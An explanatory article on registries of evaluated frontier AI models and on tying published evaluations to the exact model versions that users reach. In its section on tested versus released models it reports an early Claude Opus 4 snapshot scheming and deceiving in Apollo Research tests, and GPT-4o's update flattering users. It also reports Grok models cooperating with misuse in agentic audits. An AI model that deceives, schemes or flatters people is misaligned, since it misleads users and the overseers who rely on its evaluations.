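# Registries of evaluated frontier AI models: linking each evaluation to the model people use

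## What a registry of evaluated models is for

In AI governance, a model registry is a central database in which the developers of the most capable AI models enter each model they release. Governments have long kept registers of companies, cars, medical devices and pesticides, and since 2023 researchers have proposed one for AI. The early proposals were for a registry that governments would consult. A registry of evaluated models also serves people who use AI systems. Its entries also record who tested each model, which version they tested and what they found, so users can check whether the system they are using is the one that was tested.

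A product name and a published test report cannot settle that question, because the name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the identifier deepseek-chat since May 2024 through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced ten documented releases behind that identifier over nineteen months. A customer who had read a safety report on an early release had no assurance that it applied to the later ones.

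For GPT-5, OpenAI published a forty-page system card (a developer's own account of a model's tests and risks) with results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API, however, offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI did not state in the card which snapshot its testers had used, so an outside auditor who queries the API cannot tell which one produced the reported scores.

Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could link published evaluations to the models offered by nine companies that run public APIs for their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used only what an outsider can read or query. All nine companies gave their models versioned or dated identifiers, and seven published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had tested, and the match was partial because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities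 were the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. At none of the nine could an outsider confirm that an API response came from the evaluated model. The response includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and nothing public ties it to the software that produced the answer. Users of consumer chatbots know even less, because none of the seven companies that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

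One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so a company's place in the ranking could change with a second scorer. The zero is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples on every criterion that all nine companies had failed. The zero reflects only what companies disclose, so a company may well serve exactly the model it tested, but its users have no way of telling.

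### Models, versions and deployed systems

People use the word "model" for several different things, and a registry has to distinguish between them. Training produces weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. One set of weights is a model version. Users interact with a deployed system, in which the provider runs a model version together with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), filters that block or divert certain requests, tools such as web search, and other settings.

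A provider can change any of these parts without changing the weights. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same version of GPT-5 can behave differently on the two services.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5's safeguards also pass queries on certain topics to a different, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

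Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable 5 for customers who used it for AI research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After researchers complained, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests of this kind would from then on "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". According to Anthropic's support site, users can now turn off the automatic switch, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. A test of Mythos 5 would therefore not establish how Fable 5 behaves, even though the two models have identical weights. Testing Fable 5's weights would also leave out the answers that come from Opus 4.8.

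A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its day. There is some disagreement about which models qualify. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation and suggests the amount of computing used in training as a first approximation. Lawmakers have mostly used that measure. For example, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). No model had exceeded that threshold when the paper was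 written, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Developers evaluate their own models, but an evaluator is a regulator, government institute or private auditor that tests a model so that others can rely on the results. Evaluators' work varies greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "auditing" for a demanding form of it, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information assess a developer's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety and security claims.

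*AI Model Registries: A Regulatory Review* notes that engineering teams often use "model registry" to mean a private database of trained models, where developers track versions and compare training runs. Such a database may hold the version history a careful customer would want, but the customer cannot see it, and the company can arrange it as it likes. A governance registry, by contrast, is kept by someone outside the company, and in most designs the law requires companies to file with it.

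### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) set out a short plan for such a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative AI, and that even the companies could only guess at what their competitors were building.

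Under the plan, each government would set a threshold by size and capability, near and slightly above GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. A developer with a model over the threshold would have to give the registry a confidential description of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and training files. Inadequate or deceptive filings would bring substantial penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry. Removal would be a serious penalty because the law would also forbid anyone, including companies, individuals and government bodies, to deploy an unregistered model above the threshold or use its services. Customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration.

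*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restated the plan and explained some of its choices. The threshold was set at the point where governments could no longer see what developers were building. It was not a judgement about where danger begins, and the three authors expected it to move as models improved. The duty on buyers resembles an employer's duty to check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. It spreads enforcement across the market and covers foreign developers, who would need to register to sell their models. Officials who learned of a grave risk could also quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

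Neither version of the plan requires anyone to test a model. The 2026 version has developers report which tests they have run, but it prescribes no tests and sets no standard to meet. Hadfield and colleagues defended this restraint, arguing that officials need to know what exists before they can regulate it well. They defended confidentiality as a way to protect trade secrets, and contrasted their plan with the draft EU AI Act then under debate, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

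Anderljung and colleagues, including Hadfield, also asked for registration in 2023. They listed "registration and reporting requirements" as one of three building blocks of regulation, together with a process for setting safety standards and mechanisms to make developers comply. They again argued that regulators need visibility, because regulators who do not understand a technology may regulate the wrong things or write rules that backfire. They went further than the Carnegie plan by considering a possible later step, which was to require licences for developing or deploying the riskiest models.

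The detailed design that McKernon and colleagues published in 2024 has the same orientation. Its four purposes are monitoring, enforcement, better-informed regulation and public-sector expertise, and it treats mandatory third-party evaluations only as something a registry might eventually include. Adoption has lagged behind the proposals. In early 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States still had no AI-specific registration regime. That November, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

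### From government visibility to user verification

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) arrived at registration from a different question, namely when users could reasonably trust AI systems if regulators might cut corners to save money. They count private audit firms, which have their own profits to protect, as regulators. In their mathematical model, users can make careful regulation and safe development pay by relying on an AI system only when its regulator has a good reputation, provided that regulation does not cost too much.

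Such users need reputations to guide their choices. Model registration is therefore "an essential prerequisite", they argued, because "users need to know which regulatory evaluations match which AI systems".

Suppose an auditor approves a model and, some months later, a product sold under the same name causes harm. If nobody can establish whether the product was running the approved version, the auditor can deny responsibility. A competing auditor who did sloppy work on another model can do the same after the next failure. These failures then don't affect either auditor's reputation, so users can't learn from them which auditors to trust.

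Alalawi and colleagues made this claim about registration when discussing policy, and did not derive it from their model. They assumed in their equations that every regulator's reputation is already public, and argued that this would require registration in practice. They cited the Carnegie plan in support, but it would not meet that need. Its filings are confidential, so a customer could learn that a model was on the register but not who had tested it or with what result. The plan also involves no evaluators, so there would be no evaluations to match to the registered models.

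The two purposes call for different information. A government that wants an overview of the field needs broad information, including how large the models are, what went into them, and what their developers know about the dangers. It can tolerate some vagueness about which snapshot is running today, and much of what it collects is commercially sensitive. A user needs far less information, and none about architecture or training data, but it has to be exact. The user needs to know which version the evaluator tested, who the evaluator was, what they found, and what evidence shows that the same version is now answering.

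The two are compatible in principle, since a registry could publish those few facts and keep the rest of a filing secret. Hadfield accepts that separate public-transparency rules could run alongside a confidential registry.

Hadfield's plan comes closest to meeting the user's need with the suggestion that buyers might verify a model's registration continually, perhaps at every API call. This would confirm whether the named model is registered, but would not by itself show that the provider is running the model that was evaluated. Hadfield notes in the same paper that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a provider has modified a proprietary model since its evaluation, or which model it has routed a given prompt to.

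Few individuals would consult a registry before asking a chatbot a question. Alalawi and colleagues were thinking particularly of large enterprises that build services for many other people, which have both a reason to check and the staff to do it.

### The chain from a test to a user

For a user to rely on an evaluation, five links have to hold.

1. A defined version. The registry entry has to specify which weights it covers and, where the test depended on them, which prompt, filters and settings. Without this, "the tested model" could be any of the ten releases behind deepseek-chat.

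2. An evaluation record, the part of the entry that sets out who tested the version, when, how and with what result. Without it, registration shows only that a model exists and that somebody has filed a form. The record has to be candid about its own object, too: *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, includes the question whether the results came from a version other than the released one.

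3. A binding, meaning evidence that ties the record to particular weights or to a particular running service. Without it, a provider could substitute a cheaper or less safe model under an entry that is accurate in every other respect, and its customers could not distinguish it from an honest competitor. None of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey gave outsiders this evidence.

4. A public lookup, through which a user can find the entry for the system at hand and read at least the part that concerns its evaluation. Without it, the record may help a government but leaves the user with the provider's word.

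5. A track record for the evaluator, built up from past evaluations and what later came to light about the models concerned. Without it, a user can confirm that somebody tested this exact version and still not know whether that person's approval is worth anything.

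## When a changed model counts as a new version

Developers usually keep training and adjusting a model after an evaluator has tested it. Registry operators therefore need a rule for when a changed model gets its own entry, and a way to show users which evaluations still apply to it.

### Changes to the weights and changes around them

Further training alters a model's weights. After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it by showing it examples of good answers and then rewarding it for responses that score well. More post-training can change how a model behaves without changing its size, and it often continues after testing has begun. Some of OpenAI's published results for its reasoning model o1 came from a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended. OpenAI then trained o1 further to follow instructions and formats better. In the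 *Scope of testing* section of its system card, OpenAI described these improvements as incremental and judged that its earlier frontier testing still applied. All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a near-final checkpoint.

Compression alters the weights too. A common method, quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion weights, which would fill about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At four bits each, which allows only sixteen possible values per weight, they fill about 55 gigabytes, and the model fits on a single high-end chip. A compressed copy is meant to behave like the original, but nobody can be sure how closely it does without testing it.

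Other changes affect the deployed system but not the weights, and their effects can still be large. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports automated audits that pressed the company's models to cooperate with misuse. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, the older Grok 4 broke the rules 16% of the time and Grok 4.20 18%. When the testers overrode the system prompt, Grok 4.20's rate rose to 32%, while Grok 4's stayed at 16%. For Grok 4.20, the new prompt made more difference than the move from Grok 4 had. xAI attributed the rise to better instruction-following, since a model that obeys its system prompt more closely will also obey one that encourages misuse.

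Filters can greatly change a model's responses in one area while barely changing its average results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 gives results for tens of thousands of requests that clearly broke the company's usage policy. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them on its own and to 98.76% with the extra safeguards that Anthropic added for release. But when Anthropic re-ran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

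Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers, is another setting that users or providers can change. On the same test, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 97.92% of the time in its standard mode and 98.94% of the time when it reasoned at length. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI measures safety at the lowest effort its products offer, because most people use that setting, and measures capabilities at the highest. Paying ChatGPT users can move between the two with a slider. Those who turn it up get a configuration that OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities, but the safety scores come from the lowest setting.

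Providers can also add tools, run several copies of a model together, or route some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.20 has a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.19 in single-agent mode and 0.26 in multi-agent mode. xAI ran most of its safety tests only in single-agent mode.

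### The family rule

McKernon and colleagues proposed the most detailed rule for updates. They note that one model name often covers many models. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and the largest was about a thousand times the size of the smallest. By 2024 the name could cover at least fifty models. A full filing for each would burden developers and registry staff, so the proposal lets one entry cover a family of similar versions. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly allows a single registration for medicines that contain the same active ingredient in different strengths.

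The developer would file a complete submission for the family's most capable version. A later version would need a complete submission only if it exceeded the most capable one by a set margin. The suggested margin is 20% in model size, total training compute or amount of training data. A similar test would apply to dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that reliable evaluations for this did not yet exist. The developer would report only the name of any version below these margins.

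Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues chose that interval because they thought quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department was then proposing, would put developers under constant administrative pressure, while yearly updates would leave entries out of date.

Families also expire, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute and data. The paper gives two different time limits. In one passage, a version released more than three years after the initial registration needs a complete submission. In another, a version released after more than two years has to go into a new family. If both applied, the three-year limit would have no effect, because any version released that late would already have to be in a new family.

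Developers would have an incentive to put all their models into one family. To counter it, McKernon and colleagues would hold every member of a family to the same security standards and the same open-source status. If one version became capable enough to require stronger cybersecurity, the whole family would need it. A developer with one powerful model and several modest ones would therefore have a reason to put the powerful one in a separate family.

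The 20% margin leaves a gap when a model grows in small steps. Suppose a developer registers a model and then releases three updates, each trained with 15% more compute than the version before. Compute grows by 52% in total (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). Whether the developer ever has to make another full submission depends on which earlier version each update is compared with.

| Version | Compute (original = 100) | Growth over the previous version | Growth over the last full submission | Growth over the original |
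|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | – | – | – |
| First update | 115 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Second update | 132 | 15% | 32%: submission due | 32%: submission due |
| Third update | 152 | 15% | 15% | 52%: submission due |

McKernon and colleagues compare a new version with "the previously most capable model". Taken literally, that means the update just before it, so no new full submission would ever be required. Five such updates could double the compute with only one full submission, provided they were all released before the family expired. But they also state that a family's entry should hold full details of its most capable version. Comparing each new version with the last one that had a full submission fits that aim better, and would require a new full submission at the second update. A legislator who adopted the rule would have to specify which comparison applies.

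Even with the stricter measure, the rule can leave an evaluation attached to versions that nobody has tested. The original model's full submission includes its test results, but an update below the margin only adds a name to the same entry, so a reader who looks up the update finds the original's results. This reasonably saves work for a government that wants to know the upper limit of what a model family can do, but it misleads users, because every margin in the rule measures growth and a model can become less safe without growing. A few weeks of post-training may change how a model treats dangerous requests while adding almost nothing to its total compute. New prompts and filters would show up only at the twice-yearly check, if at all.

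The registry could fix much of this with little effort by listing every version separately and marking each one as evaluated or not evaluated. It could keep the family structure for architecture, training data and the other long parts of a filing.

### Cases in which the tested and released models differed

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed these findings largely to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts. It kept training the model and reduced the problem, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results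 from Apollo's tests for the final model. It relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the released version behaved roughly like its other models.

With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research later ran its tests on both versions and published the comparison in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. Across seven tasks in which the model had only a mild goal or none, the released version schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. When the instructions told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Without the later tests, nobody could have known that the early findings were roughly right for the released model when it had those strong instructions, but badly wrong when it had a mild goal or none.

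The tested variant of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick looked better than the released one. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

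Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the leaderboard in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most from a policy that let selected companies test many variants and publish only the scores they chose. Picking the highest score inflates the result even when the variants are equally good, because every score contains some random error. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that a version on the public leaderboard matched the one available through the developer's API. They recommended that the leaderboard publish every submitted result permanently. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

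A registry using the family rule could have repeated the confusion over Maverick. If the experimental version was the same size as the released one and used little additional training compute, the two would belong to one family, and the score of 1417 could appear in a single entry for both.

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o long after its original evaluation. It launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, all under the same name. An update in late April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

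According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began introducing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning to the earlier version, which took about a day. Within a week, OpenAI had served users the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights again. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

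Under the family rule, an update like this one would need a full submission only if it had added a lot of data or compute. The developer would have to give the registry a name, but this update had no distinct public name. By the next twice-yearly check, OpenAI could truthfully have confirmed that the original entry was accurate.

A fresh evaluation might not have stopped the update either. OpenAI had run its usual tests, with generally good results, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. A version history would have helped mainly after the launch, by letting researchers and customers match complaints to the days when the new weights were running.

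Some of the same gaps remained in 2026. On August 6, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work kept the older ones, so two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once. OpenAI handled this better than it had handled GPT-4o, publishing separate test results for the new versions and labeling the two releases "July" and "August". But someone who knows only the product name would still have to work out which month applies. McKernon and colleagues would require a unique name for each version submitted. That would remove the ambiguity from the registry, but customers would also need to see the name in the product.

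xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test how it refused harmful requests and whether it deceived or schemed. Unless it stated otherwise, xAI took its own results from the final version. It did not name the outside evaluators in its system card or report what they found. Independent testing and final-version testing thus covered different weights, much as they had with Claude Opus 4. A record that said only "third parties tested Grok 4.20" would hide this.

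Sometimes a developer publishes safety evaluations for one model in a family but not for another. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that a search found no public safety tests of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may have tested it privately, but a registry with a single entry for GPT-5.4 would have made both products look evaluated.

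### Certified software and security patches

Certification of encryption products follows a much stricter rule. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test a module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Canadian partner agency then issue a certificate for particular version numbers. US federal agencies must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive information.

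If the vendor later repairs a security flaw, the repaired module is a new version that the old certificate does not cover, so the vendor has to seek revalidation. While the vendor waits, an agency can run either the certified version with a known flaw or the repaired version without a certificate. The programme offers shorter routes for limited changes, including fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to review the change before the certificate covers the new version.

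The family rule lets an update go out promptly but lists it under the original's test results. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, a buyer can see that a patched version lacks certification, but the process causes delay and sometimes worsens security. The GPT-4o episode illustrates why an AI registry should not simply copy the stricter FIPS 140 system. If OpenAI had needed a new evaluation before changing the system prompt that Sunday night, millions of people would have spent longer with the sycophantic version. The rollback would not have needed a new evaluation, because it restored a version that already had a record.

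A registry can avoid the dilemma by separating identification from approval. The developer would register a changed version at once, the registry would list it as untested, and an evaluator would add results later. Customers with a lot at stake could wait for those results, and others could accept the update immediately.

Partial retesting is also harder to justify for AI models than for encryption software. An engineer can often show that a patch affects only one function of a program. Post-training adjusts weights that contribute to many behaviours, so an evaluator has less reason to assume that untested behaviour stayed the same. The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy.

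### The case for regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they build, because it is so hard to define when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers often make new systems by retraining or combining old ones, or by adding software that lets them plan and act. A strict definition of a new model would require disclosures after every minor adjustment, while a more general one could easily miss the changes that bring new risks.

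Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training inputs are a good guide to what a model can do. A reasoning model performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think, even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, and shortly afterwards the much smaller o1-mini was outperforming many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about the compute thresholds that bring a model under a law, but their point applies equally to the 20% margin in size, compute or data that McKernon and colleagues published in the month o1 came out.

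Under the alternative, a law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would regularly report major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and the tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase a model's capabilities or create a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else. The law could also address dangers that no model registry would record, such as lax protection of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee.

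This is a strong argument about when a developer's duties to the government should begin, but it does much less to meet users' needs. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether the model behind its software is the one an auditor approved. A periodic company report could describe the auditor's work accurately and still leave the hospital unable to connect it to the version in use. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within a week, which is much shorter than any plausible reporting interval.

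Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposals would allow this kind of link. They discuss a duty to publish "model specs", documents that set out how a model should behave. A company could decide for itself what counts as a separate model, as long as an up-to-date spec covered every model or system it offered to the public. Lawmakers could treat evaluations the same way, by requiring a covered company to state, for every version it serves, which evaluations apply and which version the evaluator tested.

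Under that duty, any change to the weights, however small, would produce a new identifier, so officials would not have to decide when a model becomes new. The identifier would carry no legal consequences of its own. Somebody would still have to judge whether an old result holds for a changed version. OpenAI made that judgement itself for o1, and Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 until Apollo repeated its tests. A registry could require developers to publish their reasons whenever they apply an old result to a changed version, so that evaluators and customers can challenge them.

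## What an entry should say about an evaluation

Once a registry can distinguish model versions, its designers have to decide what to record about each. McKernon and colleagues drew up a long list of fields for governments, but only one item on it covers evaluations. That is too little for a user who wants to know who tested a model and how.

### The fields in the 2024 proposal

A developer would first give its legal and trading names, registration number, legal structure, address and an emergency contact. For each model version, it would add a unique name, the release date and a status such as "on the market" or "recalled". The technical fields would cover the model's size, the computing power used in training and retraining, the amount, type and origin of the training data, the broad architecture and the hardware. The developer would also state what the model does, which components it has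 made public, how it protects the important ones and how it monitors the model after release.

McKernon and colleagues use size, compute and data as proxies for capability because they thought the tests of 2024 could not measure it well enough. Their example thresholds would cover any model trained with at least 10^26 operations or on at least 10^14 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For models that specialize in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the compute threshold is 10^23 operations.

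Under the item on evaluations, developers give the methods and results of any tests or benchmarks "conducted by the developer". There is no separate field for an outside auditor's work, and a developer that has tested nothing can leave the item empty. McKernon and colleagues advise against making any standard compulsory for now because they think safety evaluations, security practices at AI companies and incident reporting are still immature. Enforcing standards, they say, would slow releases and impose rules whose effects nobody understands well. They want the registry to collect mostly what developers already know. Legislators could set standards later, in separate laws.

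The risk of false reassurance strengthens their case. If the law named a test, a pass would look like official approval even when the test had missed the danger. A registry that had required OpenAI's usual tests, for instance, would have shown a pass for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

These are good reasons not to prescribe tests, but they don't justify leaving out who ran them. Suppose a bank is comparing two models with similar safety scores. One developer tested its own model, and the other hired an outside laboratory that independently reached the same figures. The two entries could look identical under the 2024 fields, so the bank would have no reason to favour the audited model and the laboratory would get no credit. A registry can let companies choose their own tests and still require the name of whoever ran each one. That information is more valuable when tests are immature, because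 readers can't assume that any given test was a good one.

### A minimum evaluation record

A record for users can be much shorter than a government filing. It needs about eleven fields, and each one prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | What it contains | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The body that ran the test | Readers take a developer's own test for an independent one |
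| Payer | Who funded the work, and other ties to the developer | Readers overlook a conflict of interest |
| Version | A unique identifier for the weights | Readers apply an early snapshot's results to the released model |
| Configuration | System prompt, filters, tools, reasoning effort, number of agents | Readers apply a result without safeguards to a product that has them, or the reverse |
| Access | What the evaluator could see and change, and for how long | Readers give a shallow test the weight of a deep one |
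| Dates | Start and end of testing, and publication | Readers think a test came after a change that it preceded |
| Test | Its name, edition and grading method | Readers compare scores from different editions |
| Result | Score, number of attempts, excluded runs and margin of error | Readers mistake luck for a difference between models |
| Not tested | Risks and settings that the evaluator left out | Readers take silence for a pass |
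| Expiry | A date or event after which the result needs review | Readers rely on a result that better methods have overtaken |
| Corrections | Dated corrections and withdrawals, with reasons | Readers rely on a result that its evaluator no longer defends |

The developer and the evaluator should each complete and sign their own part of the entry, because neither can fill in all of it. The developer knows which weights it handed over, and the evaluator knows what it did with them and what it found. A developer could omit an unwelcome result if it filed alone, and an evaluator would usually have to take the developer's word for which version it tested.

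The payer field shows who paid for the evaluation, but payment by the developer need not disqualify the work. Apollo Research was working for Anthropic when it advised against deploying the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Customers can better judge whether money affects an evaluator's findings if they can see which clients paid it and what it told them.

A product name is not enough for the version field, even when the evaluator is careful. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same product, which succeeded in 6 of 10. An entry that names only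 "Claude Mythos Preview" could accurately give either figure.

The same two results show why a score needs a margin of error. The success rate doubled, but with only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce such a gap. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a customer can't conclude from these counts alone that the newer checkpoint was better at hacking.

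Finer measurements help when attempts are few. AISI also counted the steps each model completed, and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of 32, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The number of attempts depended on the token budget. Some models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, while others had fifteen runs of up to 10 million and only five that could continue to 100 million. A record that gave one number of attempts for the whole test would make the results at the larger budget look more reliable than they were.

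Expiry matters most for entries that report no dangerous capability, because another evaluator may succeed with better tools, a larger budget or a different prompt. Once a particular version has broken into a network, later research cannot undo the demonstration, although it may reveal a flaw in the setup. Entries that report a failure should therefore come up for review sooner than those that report a success. Nobody has established how soon, so a registry might begin with a fixed period and bring the review forward whenever evaluators adopt a substantially better method.

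### What existing reporting standards would contribute

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models, already covers much of what an entry should say. It starts with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a report should explain which threat a test bears on, how its makers built and graded it, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. The report should also give the model's performance and a comparison, such as human experts' scores, and explain how the developer interpreted the results.

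STREAM would greatly improve the test and result fields. But a developer could follow it fully without involving any outsider, so it does little to help the bank that wants to know whether someone independent has looked at the model.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls for six kinds of context: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, which methods the auditor used, what access and resources it had, what protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined omitted important context, such as auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. A registry could take its evaluator, payer and access fields almost directly from this list.

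*Evaluation Cards* would add its check on whether the tested version was the released one. All three standards describe documents, however, which usually don't change after publication. Registry staff have to keep an entry accurate for as long as people use the model, so they also need the fields for expiry and corrections. They also need a fixed format so that a customer's software can compare two hundred entries. A reader can cope if one report describes safeguards as "mitigations" and another as "filters", but the software needs every entry to use the same terms.

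### A worked entry: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than another range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password.

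The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models and the team. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions in the technical report, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the test dates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds details of the runs and OpenAI's comments. The entry below draws on all four, and "blank" marks information that none of them gives.

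| Field | Entry for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | AISI, Cyber and Autonomous Systems team |
| Payer | Blank. AISI is part of a UK government department, but the accounts do not say who paid for the model usage |
| Version | A pre-release version; snapshot identifier blank |
| Configuration | Cyber safeguards off, no internet access; system prompt and reasoning effort blank |
| Access | Use of the model without its cyber safeguards; any access to weights or internal documents blank |
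| Dates | Tested November 10 to 13, 2026; published December 1 |
| Test | Zero Energy, in its first use; edition number blank |
| Result | Success in 12 of 12 runs; median 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168; margin of error blank |
| Not tested | Evading human defenders, keeping access, causing real damage, attacking cloud systems, helping a human attacker, performance with safeguards on |
| Expiry | Blank |
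| Corrections | AISI disclosed a setup error; procedure for later corrections or withdrawal blank |

A technical report can contain much more than a registry entry, but customers should not have to search the report to learn which version the evaluator tested.

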